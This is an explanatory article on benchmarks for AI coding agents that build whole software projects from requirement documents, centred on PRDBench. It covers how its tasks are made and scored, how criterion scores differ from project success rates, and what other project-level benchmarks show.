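# Evaluating multi-agent coding systems on whole software projects: what PRDBench and similar benchmarks measure

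## What are project-level coding tasks, and what is a multi-agent coding system?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare systems that write software, and the tasks have grown as the systems have improved. In 2021, a typical task was to write one short function. In some benchmarks, the system now starts with an empty folder and a product requirement document (PRD), which describes what the program must do. A task is project-level if its output is a complete, runnable program of several files. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such benchmark, PRDBench, which has 50 Python projects.

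Every system that attempts these tasks is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training lets it write code as well as prose. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Companies usually charge for their models by the token, so a token count is a rough measure of cost.

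### One program, three kinds of test

One example is an expense tracker that runs on the command line, where users type instructions as text. The command `add 12.50 food` stores an expense, and `report march` prints March's total for each category.

The smallest kind of test covers a single function inside that program. The model receives the function's name, its inputs and a short description, such as "given a list of expenses, return the total for each category", and writes the function, perhaps five lines of code. A script then runs unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. One test might pass in food expenses of 4 and 6 and check that the food total is 10. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems of this form with an average of 7.7 unit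 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the public code on which their models had trained already contained solutions to many well-known exercises. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try at each, while GPT-3, a general model without the extra training on code, solved none.

Chen and colleagues chose to run the generated code because a correct program can be written in many ways. Most earlier evaluations had instead compared the code's text with that of a reference solution. When Chen and colleagues scored their own samples with BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

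Now suppose that the tracker already exists, and a user complains that expenses from the 31st never appear in the monthly report. The system receives the complaint and all of the existing code, and returns a patch, which is a list of lines to delete and lines to add. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 real cases of this kind from twelve open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The average complaint is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the human programmer's fix changes about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change. Each patch is checked with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second already passes and should keep passing, which guards against repairs that break something else. A case counts as solved only if every test passes.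 The model cannot see any of these tests while it works, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, so they are called hidden tests. The best model in the original study, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the cases.

The third kind of test starts with no code. The system receives the requirements document for the tracker, which specifies the commands the tracker must offer, where it must keep its data, and what it should do with a negative amount. The system returns a folder. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 problems, lists what the system must do in such a task that smaller tasks don't require: decide on a project structure, divide the work among source files, configure any outside software the program depends on, and make sure the parts fit together and run. The human reference solutions for its problems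 average about ten source files.

Checking a whole program also differs from checking a single function. The evaluator works through a test plan, a list of criteria that each give a command and an expected output. One criterion for the tracker might be to add two expenses, ask for the report and compare the printed totals. Another might be to inspect the file where the expenses are stored. A function-level task specifies the function's name and inputs, so the tests can call it directly, but a project-level task may not specify the program's commands. If the test runs `add 12.50 food` and the finished tracker expects `add --amount 12.50 --category food`, a usable program fails. To prevent this, either the benchmark must fix the commands in advance, or something must adapt the test to the program.

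Some criteria can't be checked by exact comparison. For example, one PRDBench criterion calls for a scatter plot with shops in blue and a central point in red, and two correct plots will rarely match pixel for pixel. Benchmarks give such checks to an AI judge, a model or agent that runs the checks and assigns the scores. In the simpler approach, called LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model (LLM) reads some output and gives a verdict. An agent-as-a-judge can also open files and run commands to gather its own evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such graders as flexible and able to capture nuance, but notes that they can give different verdicts on the same work and need calibration against human graders.

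### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself only produces text and cannot create files or run programs. The software that lets it do so is called the harness, which consists of the tools, standing instructions, memory and control loop. An agent is a language model working in that loop, reading and writing files and running commands.

For the expense tracker, the loop starts when the harness sends the model the requirements document and a list of available tools. The model might reply with a request to create a file, `storage.py`, and supply its contents. The harness creates the file and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next reply. The model then requests a trial run. If the run fails, the harness returns the error message and the model rewrites the faulty line. The loop continues until the model signals that the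 work is finished or the budget runs out, which is the limit on tokens, money or time for the task.

The first SWE-bench experiments did not use such a loop. A keyword search selected some files, and the model had to write its patch after reading them once, without being able to run anything. By contrast, Lu and colleagues tested six of today's coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, and found that they averaged 138 turns and 4.81 million tokens per problem.

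A single agent can plan, test and revise on its own. It can write a to-do list, work through the items, run the tracker with sample expenses, notice that the March total is wrong, and go back to fix it.

### Planner, programmer, reviewer

A multi-agent system divides one task among several agents with separate contexts or roles, which exchange results. A small team for the tracker might have a planner, a programmer, and a reviewer. The planner reads the requirements document and writes a design that assigns storage, reports, and reading commands to separate files and names the functions the files use to call each other. The programmer receives the design and writes the files. The reviewer gets the requirements and the finished files, types in a few commands, finds that the tracker accepts an expense of minus 5, and reports the bug to the programmer. The programmer fixes it, and the reviewer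 checks again.

All three may be the same model, because a role is largely a set of instructions at the start of a context. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reprints the prompts of an early system, ChatDev. One prompt has a general introduction, followed by "You are Chief Executive Officer" and a description of the job's duties.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) organises software development as a chain of conversations that runs through design, coding and testing. In each conversation, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, and they talk until they agree. To reduce invented or incomplete code, the second agent may ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. The system passes only the agreed result to the next phase, so that the next pair of agents isn't overloaded with text.

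In *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), agents in five roles communicate through documents rather than conversation. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, an architect turns that into a list of files and interfaces, a project manager assigns the tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests. They put their documents in a shared pool, and each role takes what is relevant to it. The engineer also writes and runs unit tests, and retries up to three times when they fail. Letting the engineer run its code raised the system's HumanEval score by 4.2 percentage points, to 85.9%. This gain came from a loop within one role, which a single agent can also use.

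Function tests were of little use for evaluating teams of agents meant to build whole programs, so both groups devised their own evaluations. Hong and colleagues took seven small software tasks and had people rate how well the results ran, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (flawlessly). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues wrote descriptions of 1,200 programs and measured, among other things, what share of the generated programs started without error. ChatDev reached 88%, MetaGPT 41%, and GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes its solution in one step, 36%. Each system came out well ahead on its own makers' test. Neither group ran a fixed list of behavioural checks against the finished programs. Qian and colleagues considered it impractical to write test cases for so many kinds of software, often with complex interfaces. Before project-level benchmarks introduced such checks,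 evaluators often had to rely on whether a program ran as a substitute for checking that it met its written requirements.

The programs were also small. MetaGPT's averaged 251 lines of code and took about 31,000 tokens each to produce, less than a hundredth of what the agents in ProjDevBench used per problem.

MetaGPT follows the same order of work on every project, which can leave files in the wrong place. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), which uses the 2023 version as a baseline, observes that each role works from the previous role's output and not from the shared task folder. Files therefore end up where the architect's early design placed them, even if the task requires them elsewhere. A test that checks for `report.csv` in a particular directory will fail if the file is somewhere else, even if the report itself is good.

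Newer systems still divide the labour among agents, but they follow a less rigid sequence or use fewer roles. Anthropic describes a planner, a generator and an evaluator that build complete web applications in sessions lasting several hours. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents OneManCompany, which scored 84.67% on PRDBench. This system can recruit agents during a project and revise its task list as results come in. A task that depends on another can start only after a supervising agent has approved the earlier result.

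In a multi-agent team, each agent works in its own context. A reviewer that has not followed the programmer's reasoning may notice problems the programmer overlooks. But the programmer loses any information the planner left out of its written plan, and every handover uses tokens. Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks depends on the task and the model. Comparing a team with a single agent can measure this only if both use the same model and a similar budget.

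### What goes into a score

A benchmark result usually appears as a single percentage next to a system's name. That percentage depends on the model, the harness or team of agents around it, and the benchmark's rules.

The model makes the most visible difference. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists results on 500 SWE-bench cases that human engineers had vetted. Nearly all the results come from the same harness, which gives the model only a command line. With this harness, scores in September 2026 ranged from 7.8% to 97%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the set because the best ones already solve nearly all of it.

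Changing the harness while keeping the same model moves the score less, but enough to reorder a ranking. GPT 5.5 solved 82.6% of the same 500 cases in the plain harness, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in a third harness, Factory. Better design may not explain all of the 31-case gap between the plain harness and Codex, because the plain harness also spent about twice as much money per case ($1.36 against $0.65) and took about four times as long. The right harness can also depend on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers built resets into the harness. Such fixes assume that a model cannot do something alone, and they can become outdated when a better model arrives.

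The rules are the easiest part to overlook because they aren't in the system's name. They set how many tries a system gets, what it may see, its budget, and what counts as correct. Codex's score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 70.2% when Chen and colleagues let it write 100 solutions to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI raised the token limits in its own version of SWE-bench Verified and improved the harness and test environments at the same time. Scores rose significantly on essentially the same cases, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

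A rule can also be wrong. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 vetted cases, chosen because one of its models did not solve them reliably, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). In one, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. OpenAI judged the flawed cases extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. Yet a system that solves 97% of the 500 misses only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. OpenAI found a possible explanation in earlier models, which could reproduce some of the original fixes, evidently because those fixes were in their training data.

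## How does PRDBench set its tasks and score the results?

PRDBench attaches 1,258 criteria to its 50 projects, or about 25 each. Writing that many by hand takes a lot of work because the writer has to understand each program well enough to know what correct output looks like. Fu and colleagues cite the example of PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce machine-learning research. Its makers recruited researchers who had published at a leading conference, and each task took them several days. For PRDBench, coding agents wrote the documents, the code and the test plans, and people only checked them. The checking took about eight hours per project, or about 400 hours in total.

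### From an idea to an empty folder

The projects came from user requests on an internal AI platform for product development, final projects in university computer science courses, and programs described in academic theses. Fu and colleagues kept only ideas that could be built entirely in Python using public data. They had GPT-4 label the candidates by subject, then picked 50 from 20 domains, taking more from common areas such as data processing and machine learning. The benchmark averages 2.5 projects per domain, which is too few to rank systems within any one domain.

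Each idea then went through five steps. First, a coding agent such as Claude Code expanded it into a requirements document with sections on the program's purpose, functions and data. The finished documents average 105 lines. GPT-4.1 then used the document to outline a test plan. Every item in the plan follows the "arrange, act and assert" pattern, which means preparing the files and inputs, running the program, and checking the output.

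In the second step, an agent wrote a code skeleton, which sets out the program's files and functions. Using the function names and their locations, the agent can turn a vague item in the test plan into an exact command with an expected output, and add any test scripts and sample files that the command needs. Some skeletons are larger than the name suggests. According to Fu and colleagues, they range from 188 to 9,185 lines, with a median of 1,279 and an average of 2,584.

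People joined at the third step, when they ran the tests against the skeleton to see whether the commands worked and compared the expected outputs with the requirements document. They didn't have to write tests or fix code. If something was wrong, they described the problem to the agent, which revised the skeleton or the test plan (the fourth step), and the inspection started again. Fu and colleagues kept only tasks that had gone through at least five of these rounds, to make sure that the tasks were sound and complex enough. This rule would also keep any task that needed five rounds because its requirements were hard to specify.

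The fifth step removes the skeleton but keeps the requirements document, test plan, test files and data. The system under test has to write the whole program, though in the standard setup it can read the test plan while it works.

The seven inspectors each contributed at least five projects. Three had degrees in computer science or software engineering. The others had studied subjects such as applied statistics, health service management and trade, but all seven had worked as developers for at least a year. Fu and colleagues argue that basic knowledge of computing is enough, even for tasks taken from theses, because the inspector only has to run a command and compare the output with the document. This is plausible for a menu or a file format, but less convincing for a difficult algorithm, where a wrong number can look as reasonable as the right one.

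The skeletons don't fully guard against this. Fu and colleagues allowed a skeleton to implement a complex algorithm incorrectly, as long as the error didn't interfere with the inspection. A criterion could therefore enter the benchmark even if no program had ever passed it. SWE-bench avoids this problem because the original programmer's fix passes all the tests for its case, which shows that a full score is possible.

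Claude Code helped to write the requirements documents, and PRDBench also tests Claude Code and other agents running Claude models. A document might be easier for a model to follow if a related model wrote it. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened, because every system worked from the same documents.

### One task: where to put a warehouse

Fu and colleagues illustrate the format with a program that chooses the site of a logistics centre for the McDonald's restaurants in Anhui, a province in eastern China. The requirements document specifies two methods. The centroid method finds the central point of all the restaurants' coordinates. K-means clustering splits the restaurants into groups and finds a centre for each, which would suit a company that wants several warehouses. The program must also combine these methods with geographic analysis and show the results in charts.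 The system receives the requirements document, a spreadsheet of coordinates and a test plan.

One criterion in the plan is a unit test of the centroid method. A ready-made script calls the system's code and checks that the central point lies between 115 and 120 degrees longitude and 30 and 35 degrees latitude. This box is about 470 kilometres wide and 550 kilometres high, roughly the extent of the province. The test would catch a program that swapped longitude and latitude, but would probably pass one that put the warehouse 50 kilometres from the right place.

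Another test is a file comparison, in which the program has to produce a file for the judge to examine. Here, the file is the scatter plot, with restaurants in blue, the central point in red, axis labels and a legend. The test plan gives the command that should produce it, which runs `src/centroid.py` with the spreadsheet as input.

Most of PRDBench's criteria belong to a third type, shell interaction, in which the judge runs the program from the command line and reads what it prints. In an example from the judge's instructions, the program simulates an epidemic and should display the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. According to the plan, the output should show the formula and the result, 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. For programs with menus, the benchmark supplies files of simulated user input, so the judge can go through the menus without deciding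 what to type.

The 1,258 criteria comprise 732 shell interactions (58%), 408 unit tests (32%) and 118 file comparisons (9%), according to a revised version of the paper that Fu and colleagues put online in March 2026. In the version published two months later in the proceedings of AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, Fu and colleagues list 1,262 criteria, made up of 729 shell interactions, 409 unit tests and 124 file comparisons. Scores from the two versions are therefore based on slightly different sets of checks.

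### Scores of 0, 1 and 2

An AI judge runs the checks. In the revised version, the judge is PRDJudge, an open model from the Qwen3-Coder family that Fu and colleagues trained further for this task. It scores one criterion at a time, giving 0, 1 or 2 points according to written rules, and its scores matched human scores more than 90% of the time.

| Type of criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
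|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The code crashes, or a function has the wrong name or arguments | The code runs, but a check fails | All checks pass |
| Shell interaction | The program can't take the input, or crashes before the expected output | The program handles the input, but the final output is wrong or missing | The main output matches |
| File comparison | The program crashes before it makes the file, or no file appears | The file appears, but its contents differ from those expected | The contents match |

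Some rules apply to all three types. The judge must run the command exactly as the test plan gives it, even if it contains an obvious typo. A test scores 0 if a module is missing, there is a syntax error, or the run takes more than one minute. A crash after the right output has appeared usually doesn't affect the score.

Under these rules, a program loses more points for a wrong function name than for a wrong answer. Suppose the unit test for the warehouse calls a function named `calculate_centroid`. A system that uses this name but returns a point far from the correct one scores 1, while a system that computes the right point but names its function `find_centre` scores 0. The system can read the test plan, so it doesn't have to guess the name, and following a given interface is a normal part of a programmer's job. But because the score combines the ability to follow the interface with the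 ability to calculate correctly, a low score could come from faulty calculations or from correct ones that the tests couldn't reach.

The judge also has to score programs against the plan, even where a user might prefer different behaviour. One sample report in the paper covers a program for Huffman coding, a way of compressing text. Under the plan, choosing option 3 in the main menu should open a submenu for exporting results. The program instead displayed a message that there were no codes to export yet and the user should generate some first, then returned to the main menu. That seems sensible, but the criterion scored 0 because the plan required the submenu.

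Two of the scoring rules conflict when a file comparison has several requirements. One gives a criterion 0 points if any of its requirements fails, while the other gives 1 point for a file with the wrong contents. A warehouse plot that lacks only its legend meets three of four requirements but is also a file with the wrong contents, so the rules support either score. The worked examples in the judge's instructions suggest 1, since a chart that clearly shows a curve gets 1 point there even though the curve doesn't rise steadily as the plan demands. The rule about several requirements is listed under fatal errors, which suggests 0.

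### From points to a percentage

Fu and colleagues call each system's result an "average pass rate" but give no formula for it, so it is unclear how much a score of 1 counts. For example, a project with 25 criteria might score 2 on 15 of them, 1 on five and 0 on five. Its result would be 60% if only a 2 counts as a pass (15 of 25 criteria), but 70% if the points are added up (35 of 50).

The phrase "pass rate" suggests the stricter count, as does the meaning of a 1, which the judge gives when the program ran but produced the wrong result. If partial points do count, the published percentages are harder to interpret. The best first-round score on PRDBench in the March 2026 version is 69.19%. If a 1 earns half credit, a system could reach that score by fully passing only 38% of the criteria and scoring 1 on the rest. This extreme case is unlikely in practice, but it shows how much the meaning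 of the scores depends on the missing formula.

There are also two ways to calculate the average. Suppose a system passes all 10 criteria in a small project and 20 of 40 in a large one. Counting all criteria together gives 30 out of 50, or 60%. Averaging the two projects' percentages, 100% and 50%, gives 75%. The first method gives more weight to projects with more criteria.

The same rule presumably applies to every system within one table of results, so these choices affect the scores more than the ranking. The problem is greater when another team calculates the percentage, as Yu and colleagues did for their 84.67%, because the published definition doesn't guarantee that both teams used the same calculation.

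### Passing most checks and finishing a project

All of these percentages are criterion scores, which average the results of the individual checks, so programs that partly work receive credit. A project success rate counts only the projects that pass every criterion. The example project above has a criterion score of 60% or 70% but adds nothing to the success rate.

The gap between the two measures can be very wide. Suppose that a system passes 85% of all criteria, that each project has 25, and that each criterion passes or fails independently of the others. The chance that all 25 pass in a given project is

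0.85²⁵ ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7%. On 50 projects, that system would be expected to complete fewer than one. At 69.19%, the chance falls to about one in 10,000.

Real failures tend to occur together because many criteria in a project start the same program. A single missing module can bring all of those criteria down to 0, while a program that starts properly may do well on nearly everything. Suppose that five of the 50 projects fail to start, and that the other 45 pass 94.4% of their criteria, with failures spread randomly among them. The criterion score is still 85%, but the expected number of complete projects rises from fewer than one to about 11.

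A system with a criterion score of 85% could complete none of the 50 projects, if it misses at least one criterion in each, or 84% of them, if it delivers 42 perfect projects and almost nothing in the other eight. Only results for each project could show which is closer to the truth. Fu and colleagues give the average pass rate in their main table and no count of complete projects.

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (October 2026) introduces PACE-Bench, which counts how many requirements documents a system delivers in full. Its 43 tasks ask for changes to companies' existing software. Each task has one requirements document, and 750 checkable points cover what the documents ask for, about 17 per task. The best of 11 combinations of model and harness fully delivered 14.0% of the documents, or six of the 43. A system can score this low and still pass most of the points. If points passed independently,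 it would need to pass roughly 89% of them to complete six tasks, though it could pass fewer if failures were clustered.

PACE-Bench's tasks differ too much from PRDBench's for a direct comparison, because they start from existing code and the checks are hidden from the agents. PACE-Bench also gives its checks different weights. As far as its published description shows, PRDBench counts a clear README file (the usual introduction to a program) as much as a correct result from the program's main calculation.

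Someone who wants to use the finished program may care about the one function that doesn't work, which an average hides, so the project success rate suits them better. The criterion score is more useful for comparing systems, because it still separates them when hardly any project is complete. It is also less sensitive to mistakes in the benchmark. If one criterion in 100 were impossible to pass, and these faults fell at random, about 22% of projects with 25 criteria would contain at least one. No system could complete those projects, but the criterion score would lose only one percentage point. Errors by the judge would have a similar effect. A low project success rate could therefore reflect faults in an unchecked test plan as much as faults in the programs.

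### First-round results

In the first round, each system receives the requirements document and the test plan and delivers a program. In the second, it receives the judge's report and can repair the program. Fu and colleagues have published two sets of scores. The older set, published in the conference proceedings of May 2026, compares four families of models, each in two harnesses. One is a minimal harness that lets the model handle files, run commands and execute Python. The other is the model maker's own harness, such as OpenAI's Codex.

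| Model family | Minimal harness | Maker's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.81% | 56.23% (Codex) |
| Claude | 45.50% | 36.60% (Claude Code) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 37.60% | 39.59% (Qwen Code) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.27% | 16.35% (Gemini CLI) |

For three of the four model families, changing the harness changed the score by about two points or less, while the gap between the best and worst models was around 40 points. Claude's score changed more, but its two scores don't come from the same model. Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes failed to use the minimal harness's tools and produced no code at all, so Fu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet there, while Claude Code used a mixture of the two. They conclude that the models rank in the same order in both kinds of harness, but their table shows Claude ahead of Qwen in the minimal harness and behind it in the other.

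Longer programs did not score higher. Codex came first with an average of 652 lines per project, while Claude in the minimal harness averaged 1,975 lines and scored more than ten points lower. Codex's programs were about a quarter as long as the average skeleton used to produce the test plans.

The proceedings refer readers to the online version for the latest results, and its March 2026 revision has a newer set of systems. Fu and colleagues ran eight models in the minimal harness, along with Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. First-round scores range from 69.19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the minimal harness to 11.29% for Gemini CLI. These two systems used models of different ages, so the 58-point gap doesn't measure the difference between their harnesses or between the two companies' best models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, while Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro,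 from spring 2025, although the minimal harness had the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, date from December 2025, so the scores describe the state of the field about a year ago.

The best score rose from 56.23% to 69.19% between the two versions. Better models probably account for much of this, but the judge and some of the criteria also changed. Those changes may have lowered Gemini CLI's score, which fell from 16.35% to 11.29%. Its average running time and token counts are identical in both versions, which suggests that Fu and colleagues rescored the same runs instead of repeating them. The reported length of its programs changed too, so the explanation may be more complicated, but scores from the two versions shouldn't be ranked together.

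### A score from Meituan

Another result came from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company that helped create PRDBench. Four of the benchmark's ten authors work there, and three more did the research as interns. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Meituan's model LongCat-Flash-Lite and reports that it scored 39.63% on PRDBench, compared with 15.36% for Qwen3-Next-80B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Xunliang Cai is an author of both PRDBench and this report, and the report's acknowledgements list two other PRDBench authors for their work in the infrastructure and evaluation teams.

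The score would be impressive for such a small model. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 68.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 3 to 4.5 billion for each token. Its result is close to the 37.60% in the older table for Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters and uses 35 billion at a time. Liu and colleagues observe that their model writes unit tests to check its work, and they link this to better code, but they don't test the link, for example by comparing runs with and without such tests.

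They also name no harness, judge or number of runs for the two PRDBench scores, although they give the number of runs for several other benchmarks in the same table. The 24-point gap between LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next is the safer comparison, if both models ran under the same conditions. The match with Qwen3-Coder is weaker evidence, because a different harness or way of counting partial scores could easily produce or hide a gap of several points. The company that measured its own model also helped write PRDBench.

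The main results table in Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports no PRDBench score for the company's later flagship model. It covers three coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and compares the model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, among others. Including PRDBench would have shown how newer models perform on it.

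## What do whole-project benchmarks show that tests of single functions do not?

Whole-project benchmarks require the system to make design decisions that are mostly already made in a function-level task. Any of these decisions can break the program, even if each function would pass its own test.

### Faults between the functions

Suppose the expense tracker's `storage.py` saves each expense with a field called `amount`, while `report.py` looks for a field called `value`. Each file can pass its own tests, but the monthly report crashes. The *RepoGenesis* benchmark (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asks for web microservices, which are small programs that other software calls over a network. Peng, Yin and colleagues sorted 277 failures into three groups and found that disagreements between files were the most common fault in the projects they examined.

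| Type of fault | Python | Java | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between files | 62.6% | 29.1% | 50.2% |
| Poor overall structure | 25.9% | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| Problems with dependencies | 11.5% | 44.7% | 23.8% |

The difference between the languages probably arises because Java's compiler rejects many mismatches before the program runs, so an agent finds out about them while it can still fix them. In Python, they usually appear only when the program reaches the faulty line.

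None of these groups covers a function that simply calculates the wrong answer, so the 50.2% doesn't show how common disagreements between files are compared with ordinary mistakes. ProjDevBench gives some indication. Lu and colleagues recorded 1,284 unsuccessful submissions, of which 740 (58%) ran but gave wrong answers and only 80 (6%) failed to compile. Most of these tasks are in C++, whose compiler also catches many mismatches early.

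Dependencies are the outside libraries a program needs. The tracker might draw its charts with a library that the agent installed while working but never added to the project's list of requirements. The tracker would then run for the agent but fail on anyone else's computer. Peng and colleagues include a list of libraries in the task, but agents still often wrote code for an outdated version of a framework, such as Javalin for Java, and the program crashed when it ran.

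A project can also have all the right libraries and still fail to load. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents rebuild Python libraries from a written description. Many attempts failed with import errors, for example because the agent had left out `__init__.py`, a file that marks a folder as a Python package. The tests then can't import the code in that folder, even if it is correct.

Other programs lack a feature altogether. In a ProjDevBench task to build a system for selling train tickets, every agent built the user accounts and the train search, but none built the part that manages seats. This can hardly happen in a function-level task, which asks for only one thing. Lu and colleagues don't count missing features separately, so an unknown share of the 740 wrong answers comes from them.

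Poor structure can stop a program from compiling even when its calculations are right. In a ProjDevBench task on very large whole numbers, agents left their own test program in the code they submitted. The combined code then had more than one `main` function, the starting point of a C++ program, and the compiler accepts only one.

Some programs contain most of the required code but never start. Peng and colleagues measured how many of a service's endpoints (the addresses where it accepts requests) appeared in the code, and how many projects started. The multi-agent system MetaGPT, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote code for 73% of the endpoints in the Python projects, but only 13% of those projects started. The endpoint figure comes from searching the code for declarations, so it also counts endpoints that don't work. Of 360 generated projects, 115 (32%) started. A missing or faulty start script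 was a common cause of failure. Projects that start can still fail the tests. GitHub Copilot got 95% of its Python projects to start but scored only 23.67% for passing the tests.

A long task also gives an agent more chances to stop too soon. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 failed to declare its work finished in 84.5% of the tasks, compared with 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 often set up part of the project and then waited for someone to tell it to continue.

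### From broken programs to near misses

Most of these counts come from models released in 2025. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *Zero2Repo*, taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard on 18 October 2026. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 17 projects, for a total of 306 runs. In 134 runs, the project passed every test. In another 121, the submitted project failed at least one test, but 95 of these projects passed at least 90% of their tests and only three passed less than half.

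A program that can't start would fail nearly all its tests, so this fault must have been rare among the submitted projects. Better models are one likely reason, but the benchmark also reduces the risk by supplying an environment with the libraries installed and a contract that specifies the names of commands and functions. The remaining 51 runs have no complete test result, mostly because they reached the two-hour limit (28) or ended without a submission (19).

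GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness completed 15 of the 17 projects, the best result. In one of its two failures, it passed 505 of 507 tests. To finish such a project, an agent has to find the last few faults without seeing the tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) suggests that agents are weak at this. The programs they built from specifications passed up to 93% of the reference tests, but when agents had to write tests themselves, the best agent's tests caught only 55% of planted faults. A larger program has more places where a fault can go unnoticed, so an agent's ability to check its own work matters more than it does for a five-line function.

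### Five ways to set and score a project

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of projects among the five benchmarks in the table below. Software engineers worked with a language model to write its 186 specifications and their tests. In results dated 1 October 2026, 13 models completed between 11.7% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 67.7% (Claude Opus 5) of the projects.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent receives | Checker | What the main score counts | Best score |
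|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProjDevBench | 20, mainly C++ | Specification, usually with part of the code | Automatic tests (80%), AI code review (20%) | Points, with partial credit | 77.85 out of 100 |
| RepoGenesis | 22 in Python, 8 in Java | Description of the service, list of libraries | Automatic tests | Projects that pass every test, by its definition | 23.67% (Python), 21.45% (Java) |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 Python libraries | Description with file layout and function details | The original project's tests | Average share of tests passed | 40.2% in the original study |
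| E2E-SWE | 186 in 11 languages | Specification | Newly written tests | Projects that pass every test, averaged over four runs | 67.7% |
| Zero2Repo | 17 in six languages | Requirements document, contract for commands and functions | Tests rewritten to fit the contract | Projects that pass every test in one run | 88.2% (15 of 17) |

Judging by the averages that Lu and colleagues published, 15 of ProjDevBench's 20 problems come with part of the code and the other five start with no code. Codex with GPT-5 scored 79.24 on the tests for the 15 problems and 69.22 on those for the other five. Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped further, from 71.10 to 36.63. The two groups contain different problems, so the missing code may not explain all of the difference in scores.

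Lu and colleagues also report an acceptance rate of 27.38%, meaning that 484 of 1,768 submissions were accepted. Agents could submit several times, up to a limit of between 2 and 18 depending on the problem. An agent that fails three times and then succeeds has solved the problem, but only 25% of its submissions count as accepted. The acceptance rate can therefore differ from the share of projects completed, and it can't be converted into that share because some problems also have several parts that the system judges separately.

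Peng and colleagues count a RepoGenesis project as a success only if it passes every test, but their published scores don't fit this definition. With eight Java projects and five runs of each, the score would have to be a multiple of 2.5%, so the reported 21.45% is impossible. It would also be impossible with ten runs, which they mention elsewhere, because the score would then be a multiple of 1.25%. The published scores may give some credit for individual tests.

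### Why the percentages can't be set side by side

The rule for what counts as a pass can alone change a score by tens of points. On Zero2Repo, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness passed an average of 99.5% of each project's tests but completed only 11 of the 17 projects, or 64.7%. GPT-6 Astra in Codex averaged 99.8%, yet the two systems differed by four completed projects.

Ding and colleagues chose the strict rule partly because an average depends on how finely each requirement is split into tests. The number of tests also affects the strict rule, since a project with more tests has more ways to fail. Half of the E2E-SWE projects have 38 tests or fewer, while several in Zero2Repo have more than 300.

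Scores on NL2Repo-Bench are much lower when only projects that pass every test count. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists a score of 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark's usual measure, the average share of tests passed. Ding and colleagues ran the same model on the same projects, counted only those that passed every test, and got 22.1%. They also used a simpler harness and cut off internet access, but the stricter rule probably accounts for most of the gap. In the original study, where both measures come from the same runs, agents with average scores of about 40% fully completed only three or four of the 104 libraries.

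PRDBench's scores are averages too, so a system with 84.67% there may finish fewer complete projects than one with 67.7% on E2E-SWE.

Benchmarks can give very different results even when they all require every test to pass. Ding and colleagues applied this rule to 13 models on both E2E-SWE and NL2Repo-Bench, using the same harness. All 13 did worse on NL2Repo-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third on E2E-SWE with 61.2% and last on NL2Repo-Bench with 7.7%. The projects in NL2Repo-Bench are generally smaller, so their size doesn't explain the lower scores.

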